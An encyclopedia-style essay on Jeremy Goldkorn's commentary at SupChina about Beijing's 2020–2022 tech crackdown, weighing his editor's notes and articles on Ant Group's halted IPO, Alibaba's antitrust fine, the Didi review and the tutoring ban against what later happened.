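# Jeremy Goldkorn's commentary on Beijing's 2020–2022 tech crackdown

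## Jeremy Goldkorn, SupChina and China's internet companies before November 2020

Jeremy Goldkorn is a South African-born editor who has spent most of his career writing about China, its media and its internet. From 2016 to 2023 he was editor-in-chief of SupChina, an English-language news site on China with offices in New York. He held that job during the tech crackdown, a series of regulatory actions against Chinese internet and related companies that began in November 2020, when regulators halted the share sale of the payments and lending company Ant Group. Over the next twenty months Chinese agencies fined the online retailer Alibaba, investigated the ride-hailing company Didi and banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects, while the Communist Party promoted "common prosperity", its slogan for narrowing gaps in income and opportunity. Goldkorn commented on these events as they happened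 and tried to work out what the Party was doing.

### From Danwei to SupChina

Goldkorn moved from Johannesburg to China in 1995. According to ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, he became managing editor of Beijing's first independent English-language entertainment magazine. He told Newstex (2009), a blog distributor, that he caught "the blogging bug" during the 2003 SARS epidemic. That year he founded Danwei, a website that translated and commented on Chinese media.

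Goldkorn had his own site blocked in China before he wrote about officials shutting down other people's apps. In June 2009 PBS (2009) reported that he did not think much about censorship from day to day, because his writers worked from material in the Chinese press. Chinese censors blocked the site, Danwei, on 3 July, according to China Herald's *Internet nanny tighter than ever* (2009). It stayed blocked after Goldkorn moved it to a different server, so he concluded that the filter was matching the site's name rather than the server's address. The business survived because it had also sold research on China to companies and universities since 2006. The *Financial Times* bought Danwei in 2013, and Goldkorn left for Nashville, Tennessee, two years later.

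In 2010 Goldkorn and Kaiser Kuo started the Sinica Podcast, in which they discussed China with scholars and journalists. Kuo, an American writer, also worked for the Chinese search company Baidu until 2016. The podcast joined SupChina in June 2016.

SupChina began that year as a single daily newsletter. It grew into a website with podcasts, conferences and a business database, and by 2022 its corporate clients and sponsors included more than 35 of the Fortune 100. It renamed itself The China Project on 1 September 2022, saying in its announcement (The China Project, 2022) that the old name fell short of the seriousness of the subject. On 6 November 2023, the company announced that it was closing because a source of funding had fallen through. In the closing statement (The China Project, 2023), Goldkorn and three colleagues also blamed the legal costs of answering accusations, made in both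 the United States and China, that they worked for the other country's government. Wang, Han and Patrick, in *US media outlet The China Project to close over lack of funds*, identified the critics as American "China hawks" and a nationalistic Chinese tabloid.

SupChina also had commercial ties to the industry it covered. A SupChina newsletter from April 2018, The China Project's *Bytedance*, disclosed that SupChina produced a podcast with GGV Capital, an investor in the company the newsletter discussed.

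### Notes, articles and conversations

Goldkorn's commentary on the crackdown took three forms, and they are not equally good evidence of what he thought.

Goldkorn's most frequent form of commentary was the editor's note, a short signed comment that opened SupChina's daily newsletter for subscribers. *Editor's Note for Wednesday, August 24, 2022* (Goldkorn, 2022) is typical. It has a few sentences under the words "My thoughts today" about a quarrel over the name of a Pride event in Taiwan, then links to an interview, notices of events and a Chinese word of the day. These notes are the best material for judging his foresight because they record what he thought on a given date, before he knew how events would turn out, though they leave little room for his reasons.

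Goldkorn explained his reasoning in signed articles, which are rarer than his newsletter comments. He had space there to make a case and answer objections, so a claim in an article deserves more weight than a quip in a newsletter.

The podcast needs the most care as evidence of Goldkorn's own views. In September 2021 he and Kuo recorded an episode, Sinica Podcast's *What's the deal with the Red New Deal?*, in which two guests discussed for well over an hour whether the crackdowns formed a single programme. Conversation can reveal doubts that a writer would edit out, but a host's question doesn't prove that he holds the view behind it. The phrase "Red New Deal" was also shared by the whole SupChina staff, as the site's collective name for the crackdowns and social measures.

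The same caution applies to the newsletters, which included items by different writers. In one November 2018 issue, Goldkorn is credited with some items and his colleague Sky Canaves with the report on the trade war. Unsigned and staff-written pieces are evidence only of the site's views, not of Goldkorn's own.

When SupChina became The China Project, the company replaced the old name in its back issues, so pages from 2020 and 2021 now carry the later name. The mechanical replacement also garbled the announcement of 24 August 2022, which now gives the change as "from The China Project to The China Project". *Editor's Note for Wednesday, July 20, 2022* (Goldkorn, 2022) has the same defect. Any page dated before September 2022 that carries the later name is a SupChina page.

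### What he thought of the Party and the internet companies

By 2020 Goldkorn had been writing about the state and the Chinese internet for well over a decade, and his position was fairly settled. In *Behind The Great Firewall*, a 2012 chapter in The China Story's yearbook, he argued that private media obeyed the state because they depended on publishing permits. The state had once allowed only Party and government bodies to publish, but from the 1990s private investors could rent or buy a permit. Since officials could cancel the permit for a "political error", owners had "a strong commercial incentive to toe the line", whatever their politics.

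A year later, in *China's Internet*, Goldkorn described how regulators at first left Chinese blog companies largely alone because they were small. Then blogging went mainstream, and the large portal Sina started a blog service in October 2005. On 9 April 2006 a "Civilised Internet" campaign appeared simultaneously in the *People's Daily*, on the state news agency's website and on the front pages of the big Beijing internet companies. Within two weeks websites were signing a "self-discipline pact". Goldkorn wrote that such pledges gave "a participatory patina to forced compliance", and he ended the chapter by concluding that the state always has the last word on the Chinese internet.

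This is an early description of what scholars call campaign-style politics, in which the government uses slogans and mobilises many agencies at once to pursue one goal. Anyone who had read the chapter before 2020 would recognise the sequence of neglect, growth, sudden discipline and public pledges.

He also made business forecasts. At the end of December 2017, the internet regulator ordered Toutiao, a news app belonging to ByteDance, to suspend updates because of vulgar content. *Toutiao in trouble*, a China Project newsletter with Goldkorn's initials under the greeting, suggests in the first person that censorship could destroy the business. It argues that censorship made most Chinese news apps dull, while Toutiao's software let readers skip the dull material, so they would have no reason to open the app without the "vulgar" items. The pressure did get worse. In April 2018, regulators had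 Toutiao removed from app stores for three weeks and permanently closed ByteDance's joke-sharing app, and the founder, Zhang Yiming, published an apology. ByteDance still kept growing, largely on short video. Goldkorn had allowed for this by pointing to the company's other products, so his forecast was not exactly wrong, but he predicted the state's actions better than their effect on the company.

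Goldkorn was blunter about Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba. In November 2018 the *People's Daily* identified Ma as a Party member, which surprised people because he had suggested that he preferred to stay out of politics (Mcmorrow, 2018, *Jack Ma, China's richest man, is a Communist Party member*). The *Wall Street Journal* reported that China's most famous capitalist was a Communist. Goldkorn offered a correction under the heading "Jack Ma, expedientist" in *Gene-edited babies*, a China Project newsletter named after its lead story. He wrote that joining the Party was no longer something actual communists did, and that Ma "needs to keep the Communist Party happy" or risk losing both his fortune and his freedom. In Goldkorn's view, Ma would do whatever protected his business, as many Chinese entrepreneurs would.

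In The China Project's Sinica episode *The world according to Jeremy Goldkorn*, released in August 2019, Goldkorn said he aimed to tell the truth about China while being sympathetic to it. He complained about Americans who demonised the Chinese and older China specialists who softened reality to avoid giving offence.

So Goldkorn went into November 2020 believing that private internet companies existed only because the government tolerated them, and that their owners knew it. In these earlier pieces he wrote about speech and loyalty, and little about lending, monopoly or the handling of personal data. It was unclear how well a theory of censorship could explain a fine for anticompetitive contracts.

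### The companies and the agencies above them

The four companies that matter most here are Alibaba, Ant Group, Tencent and Didi. All were platform companies, meaning that their online services connected buyers, sellers, drivers, borrowers or other users with one another. Alibaba ran China's largest online marketplaces. Ant Group, which was about one-third owned by Alibaba, ran the payment app Alipay and used it to offer loans, insurance and investment funds. Banks and other partners funded nearly all the loans, and Ant kept only about 2 per cent of them on its own books. Tencent was the world's biggest distributor of online games and owned WeChat, a messaging app with more than a billion users. Its payment service and Alipay together handled almost all mobile payments in China. Didi was the dominant ride-hailing service, having absorbed its main domestic rival in 2015 and Uber's Chinese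 business in 2016.

Officials had policed what people could say on such services for years, but they had mostly let the companies do business as they liked. Axios' *Caged giants* (2018) reported that the Party watched online shopping and gaming less closely than telecommunications or oil, but that Alibaba and Tencent were drawing more attention as they moved into finance. The Uber deal shows how loose the supervision was. Didi did not notify the competition authorities, who said they were looking into it but had published no decision four years later. The censorship system kept Facebook, Twitter and YouTube out of the market.

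These "lightly regulated" companies did face some restrictions. Fortune (2018) reported in early September 2018 that regulators had approved no new games since March, and that Tencent's shares had fallen more than 5 per cent in a day after the education ministry called for limits on children's playing time. A cybersecurity law in force since June 2017 also required companies to keep certain data inside China and register users under their real names. Freedom House, an American group that monitors political rights, considered these requirements a burden on technology firms.

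Chinese law already gave several agencies the power to do much more. Ant answered to the central bank for payments and to the banking and insurance regulator for its lending, and it needed the securities regulator's approval to sell shares. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), set up in 2018, enforced competition law. It could fine a company up to 10 per cent of a year's sales for abusing a dominant position, but no more than 500,000 yuan (roughly $75,000) for failing to report a merger, which was little deterrent to a company as large as Tencent.

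The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulated online content and data, and could have an app removed from the app stores. The CAC is both a Party and a government office, and Xi Jinping chairs the commission above it. From June 2020 it also led cybersecurity reviews, which assessed risks to national security. Officials had designed the reviews for purchases of network equipment in critical industries, and Didi became the first company to undergo one. The transport ministry and local governments oversaw ride-hailing licences, and the press and publication authority approved games.

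### How a VIE works

Chinese law restricts foreign ownership of many internet businesses. Foreigners have still invested large sums in Alibaba, Tencent and Didi through the variable interest entity, or VIE, a contractual structure that Chinese internet companies have used since Sina listed in New York in 2000.

Suppose a founder in Beijing runs a video site whose licence only a Chinese-owned company may hold. The founder sets up a second company in the Cayman Islands, which sells shares in New York and uses the proceeds to open a subsidiary in China. This is legal because the subsidiary holds no licence and only provides "services". The subsidiary then signs contracts with the video site and the founder. The site agrees to pay its profits to the subsidiary as service fees, and the founder hands over the voting rights and grants the subsidiary an option to buy the site if the law ever permits.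 An investor with 1 per cent of the Cayman company owns no part of the video site or its licence, but if the site makes 100 million yuan and pays all of it in fees, the investor has a claim on about 1 million yuan before tax and costs.

The arrangement therefore depends on the contracts. If the founder stopped paying, the Cayman company would have to sue, probably in China, where a judge might find that the contracts existed to evade the ownership rules. Before 2020 the Chinese government had neither approved the arrangement in general nor banned it. This silence was useful to the government because a single unfavourable announcement could have wiped out much of the value of the shares. It also helps to explain why merger control was weak, since a formal ruling on a deal between VIE companies might have implied that the structure was lawful. Ant, by contrast, planned to list a mainland company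 directly in Shanghai and Hong Kong.

### Main events, November 2020 to July 2022

SupChina's staff kept a tracker of the crackdowns, *China's Red New Deal* (The China Project, 2021), which covered 19 industries or interest groups by late October 2021. The list below includes only the main events and continues to July 2022.

- **3 November 2020:** The Shanghai Stock Exchange suspends Ant Group's share sale.
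- **10 November 2020:** SAMR publishes draft competition guidelines for platform companies.
- **24 December 2020:** SAMR announces an investigation of Alibaba.
- **10 April 2021:** SAMR fines Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion).
- **12 April 2021:** The central bank announces that Ant will become a financial holding company.
- **13 April 2021:** Regulators summon 34 platform companies.
- **30 June 2021:** Didi's shares begin trading in New York.
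- **2 July 2021:** The CAC announces a cybersecurity review of Didi.
- **4 July 2021:** The CAC orders app stores to remove Didi's app.
- **24 July 2021:** The government publishes rules banning for-profit tutoring in school subjects.
- **17 August 2021:** Xi Jinping speaks on common prosperity at a Party meeting on the economy.
- **30 August 2021:** Regulators limit under-18s to three hours of online games in a normal week.
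- **1 September 2021:** The Data Security Law takes effect.
- **8 October 2021:** SAMR fines the food-delivery company Meituan 3.4 billion yuan.
- **1 November 2021:** The Personal Information Protection Law takes effect.
- **3 December 2021:** Didi announces that it will leave the New York Stock Exchange.
- **15 February 2022:** Revised rules on cybersecurity review take effect, covering foreign listings by platform companies with data on more than a million users.
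- **16 March 2022:** A State Council committee calls for an early end to the "rectification" of large platform companies.
- **11 April 2022:** Regulators approve new video games for the first time since July 2021.
- **29 April 2022:** The Politburo promises measures to support the platform economy.
- **23 May 2022:** Didi's shareholders vote to delist from New York.
- **21 July 2022:** The CAC fines Didi 8.026 billion yuan ($1.2 billion).

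## Ant Group, Alibaba and Didi, November 2020 to July 2021

### The Ant suspension

Ant Group planned to start trading in Shanghai and Hong Kong on Thursday 5 November 2020. Investors had signed up for $37 billion of shares, which would have made it the largest initial public offering (IPO) in history. At a financial forum in Shanghai on 24 October, Jack Ma, who controlled the company, boasted that so large an offering had never before been priced outside New York. He also accused Chinese banks of a "pawn shop mentality" and complained about the country's financial regulators. On 2 November the central bank and three other agencies summoned Ma and Ant's two top executives for what they called "supervisory interviews". Late the next day the Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended the offering.

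Goldkorn first wrote about the affair after the summons but before the suspension. In The China Project's *Editor’s note for Monday, November 2, 2020* (2020), he offered two explanations for the summons without choosing between them. Ma's "rant" may have been the trigger, or the "gargantuan size" of the sale, and the influence it promised Ma and his colleagues, may have alarmed officials. He directed his criticism at the American investor Ray Dalio, who had written in the *Financial Times* that the fundamentals favoured China over the United States. Goldkorn asked whether Dalio was underestimating the fragility of a system in which four agencies could call in a company's owner in the week of its listing. The next day, in *Editor’s note for Tuesday, November 3, 2020*, Goldkorn (2020) reported the suspension and added nothing about motive.

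Goldkorn took a side on 12 November, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Xi Jinping had "personally made the decision" to stop Ant's share sale. In *Editor’s note for Thursday, November 12, 2020*, Goldkorn (2020) called this "hardly a surprise" and wrote that the whole thing "reeks of politics". In the same sentence he granted that many observers were "justifiably" pointing to an older grievance, that Ant behaved like a bank but would not follow banking rules. He evidently thought the regulators' complaint was sound but did not explain why the sale stopped when it did.

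### The article of 13 November

Goldkorn made his full argument the next day in The China Project's *Ant Group underfoot*, which he described to newsletter readers as an op-ed. The piece, the longest statement of his views from the first months of the crackdown, is mostly about Ant, but its conclusion is about Wall Street.

He began with what Ant had done to annoy officials. The company had taken business from state-owned financial institutions, and with Tencent it had "basically destroyed cash". It had become a giant in finance without following the rules for banks, which must keep capital of their own to absorb losses. Ant left most of the risk of loss to its partners. Goldkorn also reported that comments on the social media site Weibo overwhelmingly favoured the suspension, because many people saw Ant as a loan shark in disguise. Comments on a censored platform are poor evidence of public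 opinion, though they show that the decision was not obviously unpopular.

None of this was new, however. Alipay dated from 2004 and Ant's money market fund, Yu'ebao, from 2013. Goldkorn reasoned that if Ant's offences "have been going on for a long time", they could not explain why the regulators acted days before the listing, but the speech could. He did not consider that a regulator who thinks a company unsafe has a good reason to act before the public buys the shares, whatever its owner has said. In its letter to Ant, the exchange did cite "changes in the fintech regulatory environment". But the regulators had known about the listing for months. Waiting until the last two days to decide suggests either great disorder or a late change of mind, and the speech is the most likely cause of a late change of mind.

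Goldkorn relied on two press reports of unequal value for the claim that Xi himself intervened. Jing Yang and Lingling Wei of the *Wall Street Journal* cited unnamed officials familiar with the decision, who said that Xi and other leaders had read reports of the speech and were furious. Readers could not judge how close these officials were to Xi or what they hoped to gain by talking. Goldkorn allowed for this by writing "if the Wall Street Journal's reporting is accurate". He then offered as "further evidence" an item from the Chinese service of Radio France Internationale, in which unnamed analysts compared the speech to a slap in the face for Wang Qishan, the vice president, and so a challenge to Xi. The item appeared a day before the *Journal*'s story, so it was not repeating it. But the analysts needed no inside knowledge to say how the speech looked, and the item did not confirm who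 gave the order.

The agencies had called Ma to a surprise meeting late at night and then announced it on WeChat. The exchange announced the suspension late the following night. Goldkorn called these "classic Party tactics", meant to show the people at the meeting, and everyone who read about it on a phone the next morning, who outranked whom. An old friend in Beijing had a saying for it: "China only has one granddaddy; everyone else is just a little grandkid." This part of his argument is better supported because it depends only on the agencies' public behavior, and it would hold even if Xi had never heard the speech.

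The article also contains a broad claim about motive, that the Party is uncomfortable with "even a hint of competition for control over society". Further down, Goldkorn conceded that the decision might have been entirely rational and in the interests of Chinese citizens, and that "we do not know what happened". These passages are in tension, but they concern different questions. His general theory gave him reason to expect that the Party would humble a company like Ant sooner or later, but he could not tell from it what persuaded a few officials to do it on 3 November.

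Goldkorn was fairly optimistic about what would come next, because granddaddy was "generally a competent manager of the economy" and open to reconciliation. His example was ByteDance, which had prospered since its founder's apology in 2018. The comparison makes Ant's prospects look better than they were, because officials had objected to ByteDance's content, while Ant's regulators objected to how the company made its money. An apology would not provide the capital that a bank needs. Goldkorn did expect Ant to adjust its business model as well as confess, and he thought state banks and the state-backed card network UnionPay would gain market share.

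The article contains four forecasts that later events could test:

- Ant would "probably" list at some point, and the sale might still be the world's biggest.
- The Party's way of managing technology companies was unlikely to end in their demise.
- There would probably be no noticeable slowdown in innovation or in the founding of new companies.
- Chinese companies would go on listing in the United States unless Washington shut them out completely.

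Goldkorn gave no date for Ant's listing, so that forecast could never be clearly proved wrong. He argued most fully for his prediction about American listings. Chinese companies had already raised $9.1 billion in the United States in 2020, the most since Alibaba's own listing in 2014, despite the trade war. He reasoned that a founder who might get a late-night phone call at the peak of his success would want to raise money where the rules were at least transparent. He summarized the article in The China Project's *Editor’s note for Friday, November 13, 2020* (2020), saying it was too early to write Wall Street's obituary because China's markets had a long way to go on predictability and the rule of law. He saw Washington as the danger to American listings.

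### Ma's absence and the Alibaba fine

Ma then stayed out of public view for more than two months. He missed the final episode of an African business contest he was due to judge, and people on social media began to ask where he was. In *Editor's note for Monday, January 4, 2021*, Goldkorn (2021) repeated the question without guessing at an answer. He observed that Tencent's founder, Pony Ma, who is no relation, had hardly appeared in public either, and that nobody had remarked on it because Pony was shy and Jack a "noisy self-publicist". He added that it couldn't be a comfortable time to run a Chinese technology company with a large role in finance. On 20 January Ma spoke by video at his annual event for rural teachers, as McGregor (2021) reported in *Jack Ma emerges after two months away from spotlight*.

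On 24 December 2020 SAMR, the competition regulator, announced in one line that it was investigating Alibaba. Caixin's *China Launches Antitrust Probe Into Alibaba* (2020) explained that the case concerned a practice called "pick a side", about which two rivals, JD.com and Pinduoduo, had complained. Lucas Niewenhuis, SupChina's newsletter editor, wrote the newsletter's comment on the news rather than Goldkorn, under the same heading Goldkorn used, "My thoughts today". Niewenhuis (2020), in *Editor’s note for Monday, December 28, 2020*, listed the investigation among three "firsts" of the week.

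Chinese regulators usually call the practice of forcing merchants to choose between rival platforms "pick one of two". For example, Alibaba might tell a shoe manufacturer that sells on both Alibaba and JD to leave JD or be penalized on Alibaba, where most of its customers are. If the manufacturer leaves, JD has fewer shoes to offer and some of its shoppers move to Alibaba, which makes it even harder for the next manufacturer to refuse. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) described the general mechanism as "tipping", in which a platform becomes more useful as more people join it, so an early lead tends to grow. A dominant company can therefore use exclusive contracts to keep out a rival that might have beaten it on price or service.

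SAMR took four months over the case. On 10 April 2021, according to Caixin's *Alibaba Fined $2.8 Billion in Landmark China Antitrust Ruling* (2021), it found that Alibaba had forced vendors to choose, and so had squeezed out competition and stifled innovation. Chinese law let it impose a fine of between 1 and 10 per cent of a year's sales. Alibaba's domestic sales in 2019 came to 455.71 billion yuan, a figure also given in the South China Morning Post's *Alibaba antitrust investigation*, so the range ran from about 4.6 billion to 45.6 billion yuan. SAMR chose 4 per cent:

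455.71 billion × 0.04 = 18.23 billion yuan, or about $2.8 billion.

The fine was three times the previous record, which the American chipmaker Qualcomm had paid in 2015, but well under half of what the law allowed. The law firm Slaughter and May thought it was not necessarily harsh.

Two days later, in *Editor’s note for Monday, April 12, 2021*, Goldkorn (2021) gave the largest antitrust fine in Chinese history half a sentence: "Alibaba and Ant Group took another pummeling". The rest of the sentence, and most of the note, concerned the reputation of Chinese vaccines. "Another pummeling" suggests that he saw the fine as part of a continuing campaign against the companies. He did not say whether the competition case had merit; he had spent his career on censorship, and exclusive contracts were an unfamiliar subject for him.

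Goldkorn's colleague Chang Che, SupChina's business and technology writer, wrote the site's main article on the fine, *Alibaba fined $2.8 billion in landmark antitrust case*. Che doubted the kind of explanation Goldkorn had given for Ant. "Critics in the West", he wrote, traced Alibaba's troubles to a power struggle between the Party and capitalists, while they treated American action against big companies as the rule of law. Che pointed out that Ma's speech in Shanghai resembled what the heads of Facebook, Amazon, Apple and Google had told Congress that year. They had said that their industry was still opening up opportunities and that strict regulation would be premature. The regulators' complaints were also similar. A member of Congress had told Jeff Bezos that Amazon set rules for its competitors that it did not follow itself.

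Che's comparison makes it hard to dismiss the Alibaba case as a pretext, and SAMR's later punishment of the food-delivery company Meituan for exclusive dealing supports his argument. In February, when Alibaba was the only big target, a contributor to The Wire China's *Why Is China Cracking Down on Alibaba* (2021) had called the action apparently arbitrary. The comparison is weaker on procedure. Bezos argued back in a public hearing, whereas Alibaba accepted its penalty "with sincerity" on the day it was announced and wrote to customers that the decision was "a sign of solicitude". On 13 April SAMR and other agencies met 34 internet companies and gave them a month to correct their practices and pledge publicly to obey the law, much as websites had signed a "self-discipline pact" in 2006. Che better explains why a regulator would object to Alibaba's contracts, but Goldkorn's saying about the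 granddaddy still describes how the company behaved once the regulator had objected.

### Didi and the argument over decoupling

Chinese companies meanwhile kept listing in New York, as Goldkorn had predicted. Fortune (2021) cited a count of 34 companies that had raised $12.4 billion there in the first half of 2021, already more than the 2020 figure he had found striking. Didi, among the last of them, began trading on 30 June after raising $4.4 billion at a valuation of around $70 billion. Niewenhuis was again filling in for Goldkorn that week.

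On the evening of 2 July the CAC, the internet regulator, announced in a two-sentence statement that it had opened a cybersecurity review of Didi and that the company would not register new users during the review. Two days later it ordered app stores to remove Didi's app, saying the company had collected personal information illegally. It also opened reviews of the recruitment service Boss Zhipin and of Full Truck Alliance, which matches lorries with freight. By 7 July Didi's value had fallen to $57 billion, and on 9 July regulators had 25 more of its apps taken down, according to Lawfare.

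The CAC's legal basis for reviewing Didi was odd. DigiChina's *CAC Announces ‘Cybersecurity Review’ of Ride-Hailing Giant Didi, Just After Its IPO* (2021) translated the announcement and set out the rules on cybersecurity review, which told reviewers to consider factors such as whether a supplier of network equipment might cut off deliveries. Didi, however, had sold shares, and DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China’s Cyber Super-Regulator* noted that such a sale needed no Chinese approval and did not seem to involve the kind of purchase the rules covered. The CAC did not propose requiring reviews before foreign listings until 10 July, when it published a draft rule covering any company with data on more than a million users.

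Officials may still have tried to delay Didi's listing. The *Wall Street Journal* and the *Financial Times* reported that the CAC had urged Didi to postpone it until the company had examined its own security, and that the regulator was worried about what Didi's maps revealed. Fortune (2021) reported on 9 July that Didi said it had received no explicit warning.

In The China Project's *Editor’s note for Tuesday, July 6, 2021* (2021), Goldkorn wrote that the internet had been splitting since the 1990s into a Chinese network and one that the United States largely controlled, while the two countries' financial markets had slowly grown together. It looked to him as if 2021 would end that convergence, and he expected Beijing to find ways to "attract or compel" Chinese companies back to its own stock markets. He quoted Lingling Wei and the newsletter writer Bill Bishop, who both saw "decoupling",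 the separation of the two countries' financial systems.

In November 2020, Goldkorn had expected the unpredictability of Chinese regulators to drive companies to list in New York, and had named Washington as the only government likely to stop them. He did not mention that the Didi case overturned this argument. Didi listed in New York but remained just as exposed to Chinese regulators, because its drivers, passengers and data were all in China.

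He was more careful over the next few days. In *Editor’s note for Thursday, July 8, 2021*, Goldkorn (2021) complained of "a flood of commentary, and a tiny trickle of new information". The China Project's *Editor’s note for Friday, July 9, 2021* (2021) opened with the prediction that "the money is going to flow differently" and directed readers to an article by Anthony Lawrence, a longtime observer of Hong Kong's markets.

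Lawrence's article *Hong Kong* (The China Project, 2021) announced a "Great Financial Decoupling". He considered Ant a "domestic kerfuffle" and expected it to list within the year. He thought Didi was different because Beijing was asserting a right to govern its companies anywhere in the world, as Washington did. He called the idea that the CAC was protecting sensitive data "laughable", since American intelligence had better ways of getting it. In his view, the real cause was Xi's speech on 1 July for the Party's centenary, which he took as a demand that the United States accept China as an equal. His case also rested on an American act of December 2020 that threatened to expel Chinese companies from American exchanges if their auditors refused American inspection, and he predicted a stampede to Hong Kong. Lawrence was right that both governments were pushing toward financial decoupling,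 but he had little evidence beyond the dates to link Xi's speech to the CAC's announcement a day later.

In *Editor's note for Monday, July 12, 2021*, Goldkorn (2021) asked whether the Didi case marked the start of Lawrence's decoupling or merely exposed poor coordination among regulators. He thought it was a sign of a significant change in how Beijing treated technology companies and their foreign funding, and part of an "intentional clawback of financial and jurisdictional power". He then warned against overgeneralizing and recommended a SupChina article from that day by the political-risk analysts Paul Triolo and Michael Hirson, who disagreed with him.

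In The China Project's *Didi debacle highlights weaknesses in regulatory coordination, but it’s not decoupling*, Triolo and Hirson objected even to the word "crackdown". Ant had offended financial regulators, while Didi had clashed with the CAC, which had different concerns and had spent four years fighting the Ministry of Public Security for control of reviews of network products. Because no agency formally approved foreign listings, Didi could treat the CAC's request as optional and believe that other regulators had consented. The new Data Security Law was not yet in force, so the CAC used the only procedure it had. Triolo and Hirson concluded that the system had broken down, and that the result probably embarrassed Premier Li Keqiang and other economic officials.

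They expected Beijing to create a formal approval process and more companies to choose Hong Kong or Shanghai. But Americans could still buy Chinese shares in Hong Kong, so this shift fell short of decoupling. They also thought the media were exaggerating the threat to the VIE, the contractual structure behind most foreign listings. Didi, they thought, should be able to pass its review because it was probably not sending much customer data abroad.

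A plan to make an example of Didi doesn't explain why officials let foreign investors pay $4.4 billion first. Officials had stopped Ant's listing two days before it was due, and on this point Triolo and Hirson are more convincing than Goldkorn. Goldkorn is more convincing about the rules that followed. Within a week of Didi's listing, the Party and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a joint document on tighter supervision of companies listed abroad, which officials can hardly have drafted in a few days. Triolo and Hirson themselves wrote that Beijing would "much prefer" to keep its leading technology companies closer to home. The clawback was probably intentional, even if the CAC improvised its attack on Didi.

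Caixin reported in *Investigators Posted Inside Didi as Part of Cybersecurity Probe* (2021) that seven agencies, including the Ministry of State Security, the police and the tax authority, stationed officials inside Didi on 16 July. Even if rivalry between agencies had led to the review, they were now working together. Goldkorn's *Editor's note for Monday, July 19, 2021* (2021) was about the Taliban rather than Didi.

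## The tutoring ban and common prosperity, July to October 2021

### What the tutoring rules required

On 24 July 2021 the Party's Central Committee and the State Council extended the crackdown from payments, online retail and ride-hailing to private tutoring. They issued an "opinion" on reducing the burden of homework and outside tutoring on children in the first nine years of school, which are compulsory. The law firm Akin Gump's *New Mainland China Official Government Opinion on the Off-campus Tutoring Education Sector* (2021) explained to investors that tutoring businesses had to follow a non-profit model and could not raise money by selling shares to the public. Foreigners could not own or control them, whether through a takeover, a franchise or a VIE.

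After years of silence on VIEs, the government banned them by name in the tutoring industry. Shareholders in tutoring companies listed in New York were left with a claim on profits that the businesses could no longer make. Some investors feared that officials would do the same to other industries.

The opinion set no deadline and required companies only to "rectify" violations. The China Project's tracker of the crackdowns, compiled by SupChina's staff, later reported that tutoring companies had until the end of the year to register as nonprofits. By late October, shares in New Oriental, the largest of them, had lost 80 per cent of their value, and its competitor OneSmart had announced bankruptcy.

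Goldkorn said almost nothing about the tutoring rules at first. In *Editor’s note for Monday, July 26, 2021*, Goldkorn (2021) wrote mostly about an American diplomat's visit to Tianjin. He mentioned the crackdown only by quoting the economist Stephen Roach, who found it "disturbing". In *Editor’s note for Tuesday, July 27, 2021*, Goldkorn (2021) discussed China's new ambassador to Washington and did not mention tutoring.

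He gave his own view two days later. In The China Project's *Editor’s note for Thursday, July 29, 2021* (2021), he asked readers to imagine themselves as the benevolent dictator of the United States. He wrote that they would surely consider destroying Facebook, and would at the very least make Mark Zuckerberg pay his fair share of taxes. He thought this was "probably the right way to start thinking" about Beijing's treatment of big companies. The analogy assumes a benevolent dictator, and Xi's critics deny that he is one. But Goldkorn added that under Xi, companies, markets and even laws had to put the country's interests first, and that the Party decided how they could do so.

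In his November 2020 article on Ant, Goldkorn had conceded late in the piece that the suspension might be good for Chinese citizens. He now began with the public benefit. He forecast that social media and online retail companies would have a hard time, while domestic makers of semiconductors and other hardware would probably gain. He was unsure about the wider effects. He compared the moment to 1980, when Beijing opened a special economic zone in Shenzhen without knowing what would come of it, though in 1980 Beijing was giving up control rather than taking it back.

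### Ren Yi, Ray Dalio and Stephen Roach

In his 29 July note, Goldkorn recommended an essay by Ren Yi, a Harvard-educated blogger known as Chairman Rabbit, saying it "broadly supports my views". ChinaTalk's *Chairman Rabbit on the Tech and Education Crackdown* is an English translation. Ren argued that investors had mistaken a political decision for an industrial policy. Parents competed for places at good schools by paying for tutors and buying expensive apartments nearby. This raised house prices, left families less to spend on other things and discouraged them from having more children. Money from investors made the competition worse, because tutoring companies had to keep growing.

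Ren also explained why the rules singled out foreign capital. Most of the big tutoring companies had listed abroad, where Chinese officials had no jurisdiction over their investors, so the government could separate education from finance only by cutting off the foreign money. He didn't think data or national security was the main concern, and said that if foreign investors left, that was "a policy goal in itself".

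Goldkorn admitted that the ban would not end tutoring. China would keep its college entrance examination, parents would still want an advantage, and some tutors would work underground. He thought most families would be content if the state offered good free lessons, perhaps online. This is the weakest part of his case, because if the ban removes only the companies, wealthy parents can still hire private tutors while poorer parents lose the cheaper classes.

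Ren wrote approvingly that law plays "only an instrumental role" in Chinese government because leaders answer to a higher morality. Goldkorn had made nearly the same observation but saw it as a reason for entrepreneurs and investors to worry.

In *Editor's note for Monday, August 2, 2021*, Goldkorn (2021) compared Ren's account with two others. Ray Dalio, the investor he had criticized in November, thought this was business as normal. Roach, a former chairman of Morgan Stanley Asia who had been optimistic about China's economy for 25 years, now believed that officials were using regulation to "strangle" its most dynamic sector. Goldkorn wrote that fewer and fewer people agreed with Dalio and that Roach better reflected how observers outside China were talking, but he did not say who was right. Roach and Ren agreed that Beijing was knowingly sacrificing these companies' access to money. They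 differed over whether the companies were worth protecting, and Goldkorn summarized Ren's answer as "microchips, not social networks".

The same day, The China Project (2021) published a guide to the crackdown, which *A New Dimension to China's Tech Crackdown* (Lemert and Runde, 2021) credited to Chang Che and Goldkorn. The guide described the crackdown as "many different things bundled together" and sorted them into antitrust cases, data security and a check on capitalist "excess". It placed tutoring in the last group, under a slogan from December 2020 about the "disorderly expansion of capital". Che and Goldkorn gave three possible reasons why everything was happening at once, without choosing among them: Beijing wanted to steer money toward manufacturing and advanced technology, agencies were competing for influence, or the public was fed up with overwork and the cost of housing and schooling.

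After consulting experts, the two named gaming, advertising, health care and real estate as the likely next targets. Four weeks later, regulators limited children to three hours of online games a week. Gaming and real estate were fairly easy to predict, because officials had already restricted gaming in 2018 and property developers' borrowing in 2020.

### Common prosperity

On 17 August Xi spoke about common prosperity at a Party meeting on the economy. In *Editor's note for Tuesday, August 17, 2021*, Goldkorn (2021) instead highlighted the demand, reported in state media, to "clean up and adjust excessively high income". He thought it made sense that billionaires were giving more to charity. He called the asset manager BlackRock, which was advising clients to buy more Chinese shares, "Pollyanna capitalists".

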